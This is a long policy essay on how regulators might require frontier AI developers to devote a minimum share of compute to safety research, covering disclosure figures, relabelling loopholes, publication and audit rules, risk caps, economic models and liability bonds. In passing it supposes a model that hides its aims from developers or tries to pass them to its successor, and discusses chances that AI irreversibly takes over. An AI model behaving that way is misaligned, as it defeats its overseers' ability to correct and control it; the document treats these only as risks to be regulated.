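Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes that developers publish figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI took about 12%.

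The 6% is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research took 65% of a company's compute, a 6% share of research would be 3.9% of the total. An invented disclosure by Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, shows how much the choice can matter:

| Use of compute in the example | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
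| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that does little for capabilities | 4% |

If the last row stands for safety research, this company uses 4% of all its compute for safety. As a share of research compute alone, that is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%. If the misuse classifiers also count as safety work, the share of all compute is 8%. All three figures are accurate, but if a law required 6%, the company would fail on the 4% figure, narrowly fail on 5.9% and pass on 8%.

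The narrower denominator is also easier to manipulate. A company could raise its safety share without doing more safety research by moving some of its research compute into another category, such as internal operations. Total compute is harder to understate, but a minimum based on it would require a company to do more safety research whenever it gained customers, even if its models hadn't changed.

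A week is also a short period to measure. A large training run starting the following Monday could change the split considerably. Quarterly averages would be more informative, for the same reason that regulators prefer quarterly averages to a bank's year-end balance sheet.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a compute share does not directly represent the company's overall effort. The article also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. Hiring more reviewers might well make the company safer, but it would not raise the 6% share of research compute that goes to safety. Safety could therefore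 receive that share and also the "substantial fraction" of the company's efforts that Amodei, its chief executive, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks the filing plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A 6% share for safety would be worth $48 billion if the denominator were all of that compute, but $31 billion if it were only a research portion of 65%.

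OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable figures, and no law seems to require a particular share. The closest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must give the people who manage the most serious risks staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the level of risk, but the chapter sets no minimum for any of these. A regulator could argue that a company with two safety researchers was breaking the Code, but that would be harder to argue about a company that spent 6% on safety. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much to spend.

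### Seventy, twenty-five and five

The most detailed proposal for a legal minimum is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It appeared just after more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The forecasters wrote their proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

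Under one proposal, a frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. It could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, including all training of new models. Dean and Larsen's example company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, so it would have to cut that share by more than nine-tenths.

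Most of that cut comes from the customer minimum. A 25% safety minimum by itself would allow a company to spend up to 75% of its compute on capabilities, more than the example company spends now. The safety minimum pays for safety research, while the customer minimum slows development and lets the company keep earning money. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to think such a rule would work. Less than half of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research may be due to AI itself once growth in research compute is taken into account.

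The customer minimum also has loopholes. A developer could sell model access to a friendly company, have that company generate training data, and buy the data back. It could also train its next model on records of what customers did with the last one. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data.

The safety compute would probably also help capabilities somewhat. The group assumes in its modeling that research on the reserved 25% speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The effective capability share would then be 10%, twice the 5% that the rule appears to allow.

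The full percentages are meant for around the time when AI can fully automate software engineering. For now, the group recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%, partly because nobody has worked out the details of the publication rules. It suggests starting at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities.

In a 2026 plan, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, asks policymakers to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and to set thresholds for them. The government would wait until a developer crossed a threshold, then encourage that developer to move compute and staff from the risky research to making existing models more widely useful, making models safer, or strengthening society's defenses, for example against engineered viruses.

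IFP's plan resembles the countercyclical buffer, which requires no extra capital from banks until regulators see danger building up. The plan appeals to people who doubt the danger because no company has to give up anything if automated research turns out to be slow or harmless. IFP stresses that paced development could still be much faster than today's, and that the risks remain poorly measured.

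But a company that waited for a threshold and then suddenly had to shift a quarter of its compute to safety might not have enough trained researchers or worthwhile experiments to use it on. The threshold may also come too late. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. A small permanent minimum would keep a safety team in place, and a trigger could then increase the team's share.

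### Why a company could meet the minimum by changing labels

All these proposals depend on distinguishing safety research from capability research, but much of the work is both. Suppose the law requires Dean and Larsen's example company, which now spends 4% of its compute on safety research, to spend 25%. Some of its capability teams train models to follow instructions more closely, invent fewer facts and stay reliable during long tasks. Each of these improvements makes a model safer in some respect and also easier to sell. The company renames the projects "alignment" and "robustness" and reports a safety share of 25% without changing any experiments.

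The company would not have to lie to count commercially useful work as safety research. Training models on human feedback, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT helpful, grew partly out of safety research. A regulator who wanted to exclude such a project would have to argue about its purpose with the people who designed it. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two because the company knows much more about the research.

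One response is to define capability research strictly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capability research, because they think missing work that speeds up AI is much worse than including work that doesn't. They also want a definition that experts would apply the same way even when they disagree about how useful a project is. The simplest definition would count everything a developer does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield reject this because it would leave companies no compute for improving safety, but they would narrow the exceptions if people found them too hard to judge.

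Their definition is designed for a limit on capability research. If it were used for a safety minimum, a company would get no credit for a project that made its models both safer and more profitable. This seems mostly right, because a company has commercial reasons to pay for such a project anyway. The case for a legal minimum is strongest for work that brings the company little or no revenue, such as testing whether a model would hide its aims from its developer.

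### Publishing everything done with the reserved compute

The AI Futures Project instead suggests requiring a company to publish the code and results of everything it runs on the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. It credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Under this rule, an auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published the work, and could worry less about whether it counted as safety work.

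Publication makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose a capability project uses $100 million of compute and would give the company an advantage worth $300 million if the result stayed secret. The company would gain $200 million by running the project on ordinary compute. If it has to publish the result, rivals can copy it, and the advantage might shrink to a short head start worth $50 million. The company would then lose $50 million on the project.

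The argument isn't quite complete, because the company must spend the $100 million of reserved compute on published work whichever project it chooses. If it expects a genuine safety project to bring it less than $50 million, it still has a reason to run the capability project. Publication reduces the reward for relabelling from $300 million to $50 million in this example, and a strict publication deadline could reduce it further, since a result kept private for six months could already be part of the company's next model. The reward disappears if the published result would help rivals catch up, so requiring publication should work best on a developer that is ahead.

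Published capability research would also help developers that the rule didn't cover, including foreign ones. This is one reason the AI Futures Project would start with a small share and raise it only if the published work turned out to be mainly about safety. It is also why the group would not require a US company to publish *all* its research without an international agreement.

The greater harm may be to the research itself. Safety researchers learn most from the company's newest models, code and training methods, which the company least wants to reveal. If everything they work with must be made public, managers may give them older models or simplified copies. Even if the resulting papers were sound, readers might learn little from them about the model the company is selling.

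The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise in which a company could get advance approval to withhold certain kinds of code, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could also ask an outside auditor to let them withhold more in a particular case. The auditor would see the complete records and would have instructions to make sure any progress on capabilities was disclosed. Some safety results would also need an exception. For example, a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would be useful to someone trying to build one.

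Companies would probably ask for many exceptions. METR, an outside evaluation group, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. That reason is respectable, and it would also apply to a good deal of safety research. Anthropic had the right to decide what to remove, whereas under the AI Futures proposal an auditor would decide, which would make the exceptions harder to abuse.

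Instead of relying on publication, a regulator could have auditors confirm that a company was using the reserved compute for safety and estimate how much its frontier models could gain from the results. The regulator would then adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. Researchers could use the newest models freely, but auditors would have to judge the purpose and value of the work, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

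### Checking the figures

Under either version, somebody has to confirm how much compute a company used. Dean and Larsen describe the bookkeeping. A company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, the person or program that started the job, and the code and data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit, because new chips do far more work per hour than old ones. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories. The company might then publish the totals every two weeks, along with the conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve.

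The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category really went to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. These odds assume that a reader would recognize a disguised capability project from its description, which is far from certain.

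Auditors would need to see much more than the published report. The AI Futures Project wants them to have the same access as a privileged employee. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer host a permanent team of outside evaluators, citing the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

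Whistleblowers could do part of the verification more cheaply. A large training run would be difficult to hide because it involves many engineers. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for cheating were harsh. The OpenAI episode supports this up to a point, since people who talked to a reporter revealed how little compute the team had received, but they did so only after the team had collapsed. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on serious safety risks, so it may not cover an engineer who only schedules jobs on the chips. Relabelling is also harder to report than a secret training run, because there may be no single false statement to expose.

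Technical checks can help show what a company ran on its chips, but none could settle whether an experiment was safety research. Some chips have a protected area that can produce a signed statement of which program they ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing the underlying data. Inspectors could also attach devices to a data center's network and compare the traffic with the company's logs. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors are enough within one country, and would reserve the more elaborate equipment for agreements between governments that don't trust each other.

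They would also miss compute that a company had left out of its records. A developer might pay another business to run experiments on chips that the auditor never sees. Dean and Larsen consider this and misclassification two of the most worrying ways to cheat, partly because both can happen without deliberate deception. They concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown against a determined company, but believe extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer allowed to use 5% of its compute for capability research could be using 11%. The same error would matter less for a 25% safety minimum, because the company would still be doing about three-quarters of the required work.

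Penalties for false reports would make all these checks more effective. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in their financial disclosures, where a misleading statement can have serious legal consequences. A chief executive who has to sign the figure has good reason to check that it is correct.

### A spending floor or a cap on risk

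A company can meet a spending floor and still be dangerous. It might spend the required 25% on safety research, publish all of it and ignore the findings. If engineers funded under the floor caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, the floor would not require the company to withdraw the model.

The AI Futures Project calls compute shares an imperfect proxy for lower risk, its real goal, and would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors would study each developer and estimate the chance that its work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. A regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the developer to keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month. A developer that kept the misaligned model running would presumably exceed the limit. It could get back under the limit by withdrawing the model,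 paying for closer monitoring or switching to a safer design, even one that needed ten times as much compute.

A risk cap also times caution better than fixed compute shares, which cause most of their delay while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and the models could help with safety research.

The 1% figure comes from an illustration. The group supposes that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly took over. It imagines that regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a risk of

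1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%.

This is close to the target, but only because the calculation keeps the period at 18 months, which pacing is meant to lengthen. Over 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and holding the total to 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6%. A monthly cap can keep total risk to a level society will accept only if the regulator also decides how many months and how many companies it will cover.

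Either limit would be very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. But it thinks developers might find a limit of 1% a month extremely hard to meet during very rapid progress.

Measurement is the main weakness of a risk cap. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.9% and 2%. The average is 1.1%, so the company is over the limit. If it persuades the most worried assessor to accept 1.6%, the average falls to 0.97% and the company can pass without changing anything in its data centers. As with Mehta's scores, no record of past failures could show which estimate was right. The METR risk report that the AI Futures Project cites as an existing example contains no numerical estimates of risk.

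A spending floor is harder to abuse than a risk limit that depends on an assessor's judgment. It applies the same percentages to every company, so a government would find it difficult to use them against a developer it disliked. An official who took a bribe to overlook misused compute would be ignoring a fairly clear record, while a corrupt assessor could always claim to have made an honest judgment. A floor also funds research that might take years to produce results, which a company trying to stay below a risk limit for the next month has little reason to fund.

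For these reasons, the floor looks like the better rule to try first. A pilot with a 5% floor would require compute logs, a publication rule and a few auditors, and a mistake in its design would be easy to correct. Meanwhile, regulators could ask outside assessors for monthly risk estimates, with no penalties attached, to see how far the assessors disagree.

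## How large a safety share should be and who gives up the compute

After a pilot with a 5% floor, a regulator would still have to decide how high the floor should eventually go and whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research. Bank regulators face a similar question about how much capital to require, and they answer it partly from past losses and partly by weighing costs against benefits.

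### How regulators size bank capital

The simpler method bases the buffer on banks' past losses. If a banking system's losses had exceeded 6% of risk-weighted assets in only one of the past hundred years, a buffer of 6% would have covered the other 99. The Bank of England applied this method to the 2008 crisis and estimates that British banks would have needed a countercyclical buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb the losses that followed without severely restricting lending.

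Past losses show how much capital would have been enough, but not whether it would have been worth the cost. More capital makes credit slightly more expensive, which reduces investment, but it also makes financial crises rarer and milder. Capital is at its best level when another percentage point would cost the economy as much as it saves. The Bank of England's 2015 analysis put the long-run cost of a crisis at just under half a year's national output. If one more point of capital cut the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 0.05% of output a year on average. The extra point would be worth requiring if more expensive credit cost the economy less than that.

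Using this method, the Bank of England puts the best level of capital between 10% and 14% of risk-weighted assets. It chose 11% and added 2 percentage points for risks that the weights miss, for a benchmark of 13%. It estimates that today's requirements bring a benefit of about £15 billion a year compared with pre-crisis capital levels, or more than £500 per household.

Other economists' estimates range from 9% to 60% across the 14 studies the Bank reviewed, though the studies don't all define capital the same way. Firestone and colleagues (2019), for example, put the best level for US banks between 13% and 26%. A single judgment can also change the result a lot. The Bank subtracts about 5 percentage points from its own figure because it believes the authorities can now deal with a failing bank in an orderly way.

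Economists who study bank capital could study real crises. For AI, a regulator would need to know how likely a catastrophe is and how much safety research reduces that likelihood. Nobody has measured either, so economists have built models that assume values for both.

### One developer and three uses of compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the 18 months in the AI Futures Project's illustration, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The hazard is the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI in a given month, if they haven't already. It rises as models become more capable and falls as safety research builds up knowledge.

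A regulator chooses the compute shares that minimize the total risk, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

The rate at which the developer learns about safety depends on the safety share, *s*:

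*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)

Here *y* is the rate of learning relative to the rate at a 5% share. Half of the learning at that share needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so each extra point of compute helps less than the one before. If the share rises from 5% to 14.77%, the rate becomes

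½ + ½ × √(14.77 ÷ 5) = ½ + ½ × 1.72 = 1.36.

Nearly tripling the compute therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. The developer would have to devote 45% of its compute to safety to double the rate of learning.

The extra learning still matters because knowledge accumulates. At a 5% share, each month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8%. The hazard would start at the same level with a 14.77% share as with a 5% share, but would be 43% lower by the end of the 18 months.

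The figure of 14.77% comes from the limit on lost services. It is the largest constant safety share that customers can pay for within that limit. Their share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, a cut of more than a fifth. But Gan assumes that the value customers get from compute also follows a square root, since they would give up their least valuable uses first. Their services are then worth √(35.2 ÷ 45), or 88.5%, of what they were before. If a regulator were willing to take more from customers, the safety share could be much larger:

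| Value of services that customers give up | Constant safety share | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance of catastrophe, early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31% | 30% |

The last column shows the results if the developer does more of its safety research early. Under the 11.5% limit, the best such rule starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and brings the share back down to 5% by the time capability has covered half the distance. Knowledge gained early reduces the hazard in every later month. Customers also lose less when compute goes to safety early, because the developer has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

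All these results depend on the 75% in the first row, which Gan takes from the same illustration. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start produces the illustration's 40% risk under regulation, and works backwards from that to find how productive safety research would have to be.

Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25%. The constant share then lowers the risk to about 16%, and early spending lowers it to about 14%. The proportions are similar because the chance of catastrophe is

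*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

where *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period. Early spending cuts *H* by nearly half whatever its starting value. For a risk of 75%, *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71, and for a risk of 25% it falls from 0.29 to 0.15.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

If the compute comes from customers, they lose services at once, but every new model still arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research instead, development slows, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives. Slower development also adds risk, because the developer spends longer with each model, and any model might do something catastrophic in any month.

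Slower development also hurts customers. They wait longer for better models and for the end of the 18 months, when the developer no longer needs compute for capability research and can offer it to them. How much the second delay hurts them depends on how much of the freed compute they could use.

Gan compares the two sources for a developer that already has the 14.77% safety share. Taking one more percentage point from capability research would delay the end of the period by about three days. With the effects of taking that point from customers set at 100, the comparison looks like this:

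| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | Taken from capability research, if they can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in hazard | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Loss of services | 100 | 168 | 94 |
| Reduction in hazard per unit of lost services | 100 | 74 | 133 |

If customers can use all the freed compute, their share rises to 95% once the period ends, so they lose a lot from delay. It is then better for them to give up compute for the extra safety research directly. If they can use none of the freed compute, their share stays at 45%, and capability research is the better source. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5% of compute. Above this threshold customers should give up the compute, and below it capability research should contribute as well. The threshold applies to customers' share after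 the period ends, not to the share they should get today, so a regulator would have to forecast how much of the freed compute they could use.

The threshold stays at 63.5% whether the starting risk is 5% or 90%, because both sources reduce the same hazard. But other assumptions can change which source should give up compute. In the table below, the third column gives the values at which capability research should give up compute even if customers could use all of the freed compute. The last column gives the values at which customers should give up compute even if they could use none of it.

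| Assumption | Gan's baseline | Capability research contributes | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share of capability research | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| Exponent linking research compute to research speed | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Exponent linking customers' compute to its value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | 50% | 90% | – |
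| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% | Above 30% | – |
| Productivity of safety research, relative to baseline | 100% | – | Below 14% |

The second row measures how much a cut in compute slows research. With an exponent of 0.5, halving research compute slows research by 29%. With a lower exponent, the same cut would hardly slow it, so taking compute from capability research would do customers little harm. The third row measures how much a cut in compute reduces the value of services. With a low exponent, customers soon lose valuable uses when they give up compute, so it is better to take the compute from elsewhere.

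Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, rising to at least 73% in the first half of 2026. If nearly all of that was capability research, the research share passed the 64% mark within half a year, which changes the recommendation. But the figures also include free users, internal use and safety work, so the research share could still be below 64%. Short-run studies of demand for AI services suggest a low exponent in the third row, which also favors taking compute from capability research. On balance, the evidence favors that choice but does not settle the matter.

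The AI Futures Project's full percentages would take far more from capability research than Gan's rules do. By Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute for the whole period would delay its end by about 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit. The delay would be about 10 months if the 25% reserved for safety research also sped up capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project expects.

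### When safety research also advances capability

A regulator would have to set a safety share before knowing how well safety research works. To see how much this ignorance matters, Gan tests one fixed set of shares on 13 versions of the model. In some versions, safety research is less productive or its lessons apply less well to stronger AI systems. In three versions, safety research also advances capability, and five points of safety compute advance it as much as one point of capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio.

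In the ten versions without this side effect, the fixed shares did almost as well as the best constant shares a fully informed regulator could have picked. The difference in the chance of catastrophe was at most 0.15 percentage points. With the side effect, the difference reached 5.9 points.

The side effect matters so much because safety research that also improves the models gives customers better services sooner, so they lose less overall. A regulator who knew this could give more compute to safety research within the same limit on lost services. In one version, the fixed shares left the risk at 58.7%, while an informed regulator could have lowered it to about 53.2%.

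Faster progress is therefore a benefit in Gan's model, which is reasonable if the danger ends once development reaches its goal, as the model assumes. A regulator trying to slow a race would see the same speedup as a drawback, which is one of the AI Futures Project's reasons for starting with a small share. Either way, the size of the speedup matters. In Gan's test, learning whether safety research advances capability would eliminate the worst loss, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This strengthens the case for auditors who estimate how much a company's safety work improves its models' capabilities.

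Weak safety research would affect the outcome much more than it would affect which shares are best. If safety research were a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the underlying dangers were the same, the risk would be 98% without extra safety compute, and the fixed shares would lower it only to 97%. They would still be the best constant shares within the limits.

### How much a reduction in risk is worth

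Gan's model assumes the size of the sacrifice and shows how to use it well. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to estimate that size from what people already pay for safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

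Money spent on safety removes only part of the risk, so the amount worth spending also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's rule for the best level is

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where *s* is the share of national output spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of an average person's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its output.

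That is a deliberately cautious calculation. In the full model, the baseline risk of extinction is 1% within ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. When Jones also gives some weight to a future generation of the same size, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output.

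Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero. Roughly speaking, spending is worthwhile only if

(share of the removable risk that one year's output would remove) × (years available) × (value of removing that risk, in years of output)

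is greater than 1. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the country should spend nothing.

Jones chose the ranges over which the simulations vary the assumptions, so the results show how much the answer depends on those assumptions but not which values are right. The 8.1% is the average of the best answers for millions of different situations, which is generally not the best answer for a government that doesn't know which situation it is in.

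Jones's estimate cannot be used to set a developer's safety share either, because the sums are too large. One percent of US output is roughly $290 billion a year. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan. At that rate, even giving all of its compute and infrastructure spending to safety would supply less than a tenth of the $290 billion. If Jones is roughly right, most of the money would have to come from governments or other industries. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would raise the cost of both serving customers and capability research, so the government would not have to decide which of them should give up compute.

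### Developers in a race

Gan's model covers one developer. The 12-month limit represents competition from rivals, but those rivals never react to what the developer does. A hypothetical example shows why their reactions matter. Two equal developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion to whichever finishes first, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Each developer's expected payoff is ½ × 0.9 × $100 billion, or $45 billion.

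Suppose one developer now moves some compute from safety to speed. Its chance of winning rises to 55%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 12%. Its expected payoff rises from $45 billion to 0.55 × 0.88 × $100 billion, or $48.4 billion, while its rival's falls to $39.6 billion. The rival can get back to $43 billion by doing the same, but that pushes the chance of catastrophe to 14%. Both developers then expect less than they did at the start, and everyone else faces a higher risk of catastrophe. A minimum safety share that bound both developers could have kept each at $45 billion.

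*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the same tension in a more general model, in which firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total resources over more firms raises both the industry's spending on speed and the risk of catastrophe. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off.

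A subsidy that gave every developer more compute could therefore backfire. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the critical size the market is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limits on resources, binding commitments, mergers or a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. A minimum safety share belongs on this list because it is a rule about how firms use their resources, but whether it helps would also depend on the market.

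More safety research alone might not end a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a steady rate outside their control. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the safe level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In a simple version of the model, both firms may race at full speed even when safety improves almost as fast as they can develop. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that in the same model a high enough risk rules out permanent racing, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back.

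### What such models can support

The models give very different estimates of how much a given effort reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 15.8% of national output for ten years removes a third of the risk. In Gan's, moving about ten percentage points of one developer's compute to safety for 18 months reduces the total hazard by 38%. At Anthropic's recent rate of growth, that compute would cost something like $10 billion, while Jones's program would cost more than $40 trillion in the United States alone. The comparison is rough because the two models describe different risks, but no plausible adjustment would close a several-thousandfold gap in cost. Neither economist has evidence that could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

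A regulator therefore shouldn't write 14.77% into law. The figure depends on a limit on lost services that Gan chose, and its estimated benefit comes from an invented example. Bank capital studies draw on real crises, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than six, and models of AI risk have much less evidence to constrain them.

The models are more useful for comparing policies. Gan's threshold doesn't depend on the overall level of risk, so two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 75% could still agree on who should give up the compute. They would need to agree on how quickly research slows when it loses compute and how much more compute customers could use. A developer's records could help them estimate both.

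The advice to spend early conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is worth most near the end, when AI can help with safety research. Gan assumes in the baseline that better models make capability research ten times as productive over the 18 months but don't make safety research any more productive. If safety research became more than about three times as productive, which is well short of the gain Gan assumes for capability research, the case for putting it first could reverse.

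During a pilot, regulators could give similar safety teams different amounts of compute, ask them to find faults deliberately planted in a model, and measure how many more the teams with more compute found. Repeating the test with a newer AI assistant would show whether safety research was speeding up too. The test would estimate the returns to safety compute on one task, although success at finding planted faults may be weak evidence of the ability to prevent a catastrophe.

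## Bonds, insurance and shared liability for catastrophic harm

A minimum safety share costs a company the same whether or not its models hurt anyone, whereas liability gives the company a reason to prevent harm and to look for the cheapest way to do so. But liability works this way only if the company has enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Bonds, insurance and shared liability are ways to find more money, or to collect some of it before any harm occurs.

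### The judgment-proof problem

Someone who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000. They would lose the same amount if the harm were $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on what they do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used this example to explain two failures of liability law. People and companies take up dangerous activities too readily, and then take too little care. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, then spend too little on running it safely.

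Suppose a firm worth 100 has a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000. The expected harm is 100, but the firm can pay no more than it has, so its expected payment is 1% of 100, or 1. Spending 10 to halve the chance of harm would bring society a net gain of 40. It would save the firm only 0.5 in expected payments, so the firm would have no financial reason to do it.

The firm would not choose to buy full insurance either. A fair premium would be 100, which is everything the firm has, and 99% of that would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

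A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a firm provides in advance. If this firm deposits 50 of its own 100, its expected loss is still 1, but the owners can't pay themselves that 50 before victims claim it, and victims avoid a long dispute with other creditors. If the owners added 400 of new money, the expected payment would rise to 5, and halving the risk would be worth 2.5 to them. That would still be too little to justify spending 10, and accident victims could recover only a twentieth of their losses.

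Compulsory insurance can give a firm a stronger incentive to prevent harm while tying up less of its money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting that chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of cover, the same reduction saves $500 in premiums.

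Required insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell how careful the customer is. If it can't, a careless customer pays the same premium as a careful one and, once insured, has less reason to take care. In an example from Shavell's 1986 paper, a utility worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy. Once insured, it may skip safety inspections or staff training that the insurer cannot check. In such cases, requiring a minimum level of assets can work better than requiring insurance.

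### Mines, oil wells and reactors

Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they start mining. The bond covers the cost of restoring the land, and the regulator releases it as the company does the work. By 2017, regulators held about $10 billion in such guarantees. Setting a bond for a mine is easier than setting one for AI, because the land will certainly need restoring and engineers can estimate the cost.

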